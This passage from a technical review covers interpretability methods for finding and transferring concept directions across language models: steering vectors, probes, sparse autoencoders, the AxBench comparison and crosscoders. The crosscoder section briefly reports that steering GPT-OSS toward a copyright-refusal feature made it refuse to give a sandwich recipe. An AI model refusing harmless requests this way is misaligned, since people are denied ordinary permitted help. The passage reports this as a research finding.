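The evidence for the two transfer rules is much clearer. Mean-difference vectors steered more strongly when carried by the steering rule than by the probe rule in all twelve cases. From Gemma to Llama, for example, the truthfulness vector kept 62% of the steering effect under the steering rule, but under the probe rule it pushed the model slightly towards false answers. Probes carried into Gemma by the steering rule performed close to chance. A rotation, for which the two rules are the same, carried probes about as well as ridge regression in ten cases. It did clearly worse when carrying sentiment probes into Gemma (57% and 76%, compared with 86% and 91% for ridge regression). Sadeghi and Becker did not test steering with the rotation.

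### A carried direction can work without matching

A successful transfer shows that a direction from one model has a similar function in another once a fitted map has translated it, but the two models need not contain the same direction in different coordinates. For sentiment, the mean differences carried from Llama and Qwen into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, so they pointed in slightly opposed or unrelated directions. They still had 72% and 70% of its steering effect. The carried vectors seem to match the small part of Gemma's own vector that relates to sentiment.

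A high cosine can also be misleading. In the other ten cases, the carried and original mean differences had cosines of 0.53 to 0.81, much higher than random directions would typically have in a space with thousands of dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker then shuffled the labels in the source model, so that its mean difference no longer represented the concept, and carried the result across. The 95th percentile of these vectors' cosines with the target's own direction ranged from 0.12 to 0.66 across cases. Random directions would therefore have been too easy a baseline, as in the comparison of fine-tuned models.

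Each of the most useful controls addresses a different way in which a transfer can look successful without much correspondence between the models.

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A random direction with the same side effect | Whether any push of that size would change the output |
| A map fitted on mismatched texts or words | Whether the map needs to know which points correspond |
| Shuffled concept labels in the source | Whether any average difference from those texts would look similar |
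| A map fitted without the concept's own texts | Whether the map learned the concept directly from the target |

I would put most weight on the last control, since without it a transfer can succeed between models that have almost nothing in common.

A transfer that passes all four can still carry a bad direction, because the probe rule preserves what a direction detects, including its mistakes. For example, Gemma's mean differences, which are poor probes even in Gemma, reached AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.58 when Sadeghi and Becker carried them into Llama and Qwen as probes.

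## Finding features without labels, in one model and in several

All the directions so far began with a named concept and texts that illustrate it. The alternative is to collect activations from ordinary text, fit thousands of directions to them, and then work out what each direction represents. This can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each entry in the list is a feature. The encoder gives every feature a strength, and the decoder adds up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths:

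z = σ(W a + c)

â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Here a is the activation, z_j is the strength of feature j, d_j is its direction, and â is the reconstruction. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and in some versions small positive ones too. Training needs only unlabelled text. It adjusts W, c, b and the directions to minimise, on average,

|a − â|² + λ × (number of features with non-zero strength)

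The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises using many features.

In the earlier example, cats added (1, 0) to an activation and happiness added (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the list also has a feature for taxes, with direction (−1, 0), and the activation is (3.6, 0.8).

| Feature | Direction | Encoder weights | Encoder output | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) | 3 | 3 |
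| Happiness | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) | 1 | 1 |
| Taxes | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0.75) | −3 | 0 |

The decoder computes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 0.8), which is exactly right. Strengths of 4, 1 and 1 would also give (3.6, 0.8), but the penalty rules them out because they use three features instead of two. The list can hold three features in two dimensions only because few texts are about both cats and taxes. In a text about both, the two features would partly cancel.

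The encoder weights for cats are the cat detector from the earlier example, while the decoder holds the direction that cats add. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) therefore treat the decoder's directions as the features. They used autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. Each autoencoder has about 131,000 features, of which only 10 or 11 are active at a time.

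Ordinary training methods cannot directly minimise the number of active features, so autoencoders often use a substitute, such as an L1 penalty on the features' total strength. A TopK autoencoder instead keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

### Labels come last

Training produces numbered features without names. A language model then usually reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description. Researchers can check the description by testing how well it predicts which other passages activate the feature.

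Several descriptions may fit the same passages. If a feature is most active where honest characters are being rude, "honesty" and "rudeness" both fit, which is the same problem that arose with the contrast between honesty and tact. The description also depends on which passages researchers examine. Jørgensen and Hansen cite earlier work in which a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset.

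Their own method replaces descriptions with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature gets the label "baseball" if it is active on many tokens in posts with that tag and on few in other posts. Each concept is therefore defined by how users apply its tag, including when they leave it out. For example, someone who mentions Europe in passing may not add the tag "Europe". Because the features are labelled after training, the researchers' examples don't shape the directions, but the researchers also can't look for a direction for a particular concept and have to use the closest feature already found.

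Most features don't get a clear label. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) scored automatic descriptions of autoencoder features from four small models, and only 4% to 10% reached its threshold for clarity.

### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with simpler methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts were descriptions of Gemma Scope features. Each concept had 144 training texts, some written by GPT-4o-mini to contain the concept and the rest ordinary replies from Gemma for comparison. The detection test also included hard cases that used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

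In the steering test, the models answered general instructions while a method steered them toward a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model judge scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
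|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with the training labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Mean differences beat the autoencoders at both detection and steering, and prompting steered far better than either. The autoencoders' poor detection was largely due to their feature labels, since choosing the feature with labelled examples instead raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. But word counts did about as well, so the detection test mostly measures vocabulary recognition.

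Better detection didn't lead to better steering. The features chosen with labels steered no better than those chosen by description, and the linear probe matched the mean difference at detection but had less than half the mean difference's steering score.

AxBench takes its concepts from the descriptions of the autoencoders' features, so it tests the autoencoders together with their labels. A wrong description puts an autoencoder at a disadvantage, because it must use a feature that doesn't match the concept, while the other methods learn from examples of what the description says.

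Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 that better labels make a large difference. They matched features of Gemma-2-9B with tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums, kept the 50 best pairs per forum and repeated the steering test. LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, had scored about 0.6 on this model in AxBench. For several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA, though prompting was still better.

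They showed that some features steer well, but not that most do. They kept only common tags and features that passed a screen for influence on the output, although the screen made only a modest difference. Even with their original descriptions, the selected features steered better than random ones, so part of the gain came from choosing better features rather than from relabelling them.

*From Input to Output* (2026) chooses features using descriptions of both the texts that activate them and their effect on the output. On AxBench's concepts for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, this raised the average score by 23%, from an unfiltered 0.140 to roughly 0.17. Prompting scored 0.731 at that layer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing the features most strongly associated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

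The low score for mean differences doesn't hold in every setting either. Scherbakov and colleagues measured average steering scores of 1.18 to 1.27 for their story-based directions, using judgments adapted from AxBench and the best layer and strength for each of three models. Their prompts were already about the concept's theme, such as social mobility for hardiness and helplessness. Making such an answer more pessimistic is probably much easier than working the Golden Gate Bridge into an unrelated answer.

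### Clustering the differences between texts

In *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*, Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) find directions without labels or an autoencoder, starting from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's idea that concepts are differences. They pair texts at random, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and sort the differences into k clusters. The average of each cluster is a direction. The mean-difference method also averages differences between activations, but a researcher chooses which texts to compare.

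Some differences have near-zero projections for most texts and very large ones for a few. Such differences would produce many redundant clusters, so the method gives them less weight. The researcher has to choose only the number of clusters.

Cornet and colleagues tested whether any single direction could predict each of 874 known attributes of texts, images and sounds. Their method beat the other label-free methods, including six kinds of autoencoder, on 13 of 20 tasks. Its typical prediction error (cross-entropy) for recognising names in Pythia-70M was 0.112, compared with 0.132 for the best autoencoder and 0.074 for Fisher's method, which uses labels.

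For the sentiment of film reviews in DeBERTa, an older text encoder, the error was 0.685. Guessing would give 0.693, so the method barely found sentiment. The best autoencoder did only slightly better, at 0.684. The only text-generating model in the study was the tiny Pythia-70M, so it is unclear how well clustering works on current language models.

### Matching features between separate autoencoders

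Researchers can compare two models by training an autoencoder on each, running both on the same texts, and pairing the features whose strengths rise and fall together. An unmatched feature might seem to represent something that only one model has.

Two autoencoders trained on the same model also learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights between runs. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. A similar overlap between autoencoders trained on two different models would therefore be no evidence that the models differ. A fair comparison needs at least two autoencoders per model, to show how much mismatch comes from autoencoder training alone.

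The disagreement may be less serious than it looks from the 30% figure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that recur between runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the others mostly respond to rare details of wording. Groups of unstable features can still span the same subspace in every run. For example, if a model represents the days of the week in a plane, one run might learn directions for Monday and Thursday, and another might learn directions for Tuesday and Friday. Matching features one by one would not reveal that both pairs span the same plane.

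### Crosscoders

Crosscoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, avoid matching by learning one list for both models. The encoder reads both models' activations on the same text and computes a single strength f_j for each feature. Each model has its own decoder, so feature j has a direction d_j^A in model A and another, d_j^B, in model B. The original version minimises

|a_A − â_A|² + |a_B − â_B|² + λ Σ f_j (|d_j^A| + |d_j^B|)

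A feature that helps to reconstruct only one model should end up with a direction of almost zero length in the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure this with

Δ_j = ½ × (1 + (|d_j^B| − |d_j^A|) / max(|d_j^A|, |d_j^B|))

The comparison is between Gemma-2-2B before chat training (A) and after it (B). A feature with Δ below 0.1 counts as specific to the base model, one above 0.9 as specific to the chat model, and one between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared.

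### How the penalty creates false differences

Minder and colleagues showed that the penalty can make shared features look specific to one model. In what they call complete shrinkage, it reduces a short direction to nothing. Suppose that a feature always has a strength of 1, that λ is 1, and that the feature really adds a vector of length 1 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model. For a true length L, the crosscoder chooses the length t that minimises

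(L − t)² + t

The best t is L − 0.5. The chat model's direction shrinks from 1 to 0.5, and the base model's from 0.5 to 0. This raises Δ from 0.75 to 1, so the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

The other problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder can split a shared concept into one feature for each model. A shared feature adds λf(|d^A| + |d^B|) to the loss, and two separate features add the same amount, λf|d^A| + λf|d^B|, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared one. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific features that pointed in the same direction.

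To detect such cases, they find the multiple of a chat-only feature that best fits the base model's activations and divide it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They distinguish the two problems by applying this test separately to the base model's reconstruction and to the reconstruction error. Most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder had classed as chat-only failed the test.

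The remedy is to drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features in each batch of texts, an average of 100 per token. Training then no longer favors shorter directions, and splitting a concept takes up an extra one of the limited places. Most chat-only features from this version passed the test. They included features for false statements by the user and for questions about the model's own emotions.

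Minder and colleagues also added chat-only features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. With the new version of the crosscoder, adding the half of the features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions for the first nine tokens of a reply, while adding the other half closed 6%. With the original version, Δ did not identify the influential features at all. Even the new version's list of features is incomplete, because over full replies the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it captured.

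Crosscoders can produce apparently specific features even without a systematic difference, so a good additional control is to run the method where there should be no such difference. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, compares its crosscoder with a null version and requires at least twice as many specific features as the null version produces.

### Models of different architectures

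Researchers can also compare a feature's direction in a model with its direction in the fine-tuned version. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses the lengths of the two directions and the angle between them to judge whether fine-tuning preserved, amplified, weakened or redirected the feature. The angle means very little for separately trained models, because their coordinates are unrelated.

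This undermines one conclusion that Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) draw in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They trained two small models from scratch, one dense and one mixture-of-experts (MoE), which sends each token through only some of its parts. Many features that looked shared had directions in the two models with a cosine near zero, and they concluded that the crosscoder had overestimated how much the models share. But we would expect near-zero cosines even if the models shared every feature. Their improved crosscoder forces some features to have identical directions in both models, so the cosines near 1 for those features are not evidence that the models are similar.

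*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. Because the models split text into different tokens, the paper pairs activations at points where both models in a pair have processed the same words. It also reserves some features for each model by fixing their directions in the other model at zero, which counteracts a crosscoder's tendency to favour shared features.

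Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Steering towards it made answers about Tiananmen Square read like propaganda, and steering away from it made them more truthful. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. GPT-OSS had one that the researchers had not expected, for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering GPT-OSS towards it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

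To test whether a feature was specific to one model, they used a linear map to transfer its direction to the other model and compared the effects of steering. All three features got the maximum score for exclusivity. But a transfer can also fail because the map is poor, as probably happened with the Greek vector, so this test can suggest that a feature is exclusive but can't prove it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most features in the reserved sets don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. They chose the size of these sets in advance, so the number of model-specific features isn't a finding. A model-specific feature also doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept, since Llama can discuss the Chinese Communist Party.

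### One list for several models

A standard crosscoder needs activations from both models to compute a feature's strength. A universal autoencoder has one shared list of features but a separate encoder and decoder for each model, so it can be used with one model at a time. Ognev and colleagues trained a version called SharedSAE on four models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Training usually selects the active features using all the models jointly or one model at a time, in turn. The feature strengths computed from each model must also reconstruct the other models' activations.

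SharedSAE explained 80% of the variance in activations, compared with 83% for four separate autoencoders and 76% for an earlier universal one. The strengths of the same feature in different models had a median correlation of 0.785, about 1.8 times the figure for features matched across separate autoencoders. Some of this agreement arises because the training rewards it.

The labels provide a more independent test. Labels that were clear in at least one model had an average clarity of 0.85 across all four, though only 17% of the features had such a label. The features' effects on the output were less consistent across models, with a correlation of about 0.48. A feature can therefore respond to the same texts in two models without having the same effect on their output.

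Universal autoencoders also make new models easier to add. Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on three of the models, froze the list of features, and fitted only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. The result explained 97–98% as much variance as a dedicated autoencoder, and the existing labels still applied.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) first translates all the models' activations into a common space, then trains one ordinary autoencoder there. For any two models, roughly 24 of the 32 most active features on the same text were the same, an overlap score of about 0.6. The overlap was just as high for a model that the autoencoder had not been trained on. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) object that universal autoencoders share only the numbering of features, not their directions. They propose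 a list of features with shared directions, but tested it only on vision models.

### Learned features or named contrasts?

Learned features have the advantage when nobody knows what to look for. A list of safety concepts, for example, would probably not have included copyright refusals over sandwiches. But even a large set of learned features can miss concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken searched their crosscoder's 131,072 features for the closest matches to separately computed directions for sycophancy, evil and hallucination in Llama. The highest cosines were 0.38, 0.35 and 0.26 respectively, so none of these traits had a feature of its own.

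Named contrasts give researchers far more control than features found without labels. A researcher who wants a direction for honesty versus deception, rather than honesty versus tact, can write stories that contrast honesty with deception. A feature labelled "honesty" could reflect either contrast. To tell which, researchers need texts that distinguish the two contrasts, and they can compute a mean difference directly from those texts.

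Running a few contrasts through a new model takes little compute, while an autoencoder has to be trained before it is useful for even one concept. The advantage of contrasts shrinks for a thousand concepts. Feature Stories has over two million stories, each longer than 50 tokens, so running all of them through a model takes more than 100 million tokens, at least as much text as Jiralerspong and Bricken used to train their crosscoder.

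Directions from named contrasts look more stable than features found without labels. Directions from two halves of the stories had a cosine of at least 0.994, while 30% of features recurred between training runs. The two figures measure different things, because a mean difference has no random starting weights. It varies mainly with who writes the examples, and the cosine fell to 0.87 when the writer changed. In crosscoders, features for large differences between models seem fairly robust. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five of Jiralerspong and Bricken's training runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four, but narrower features, such as one for the status of Taiwan, were less reliable.

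The two approaches work well in sequence. For example, a crosscoder can suggest that GPT-OSS treats copyright unusually. A researcher can then write matched requests for copyrighted and uncopyrighted text, use them to compute the direction in each model, and test it like any other direction.
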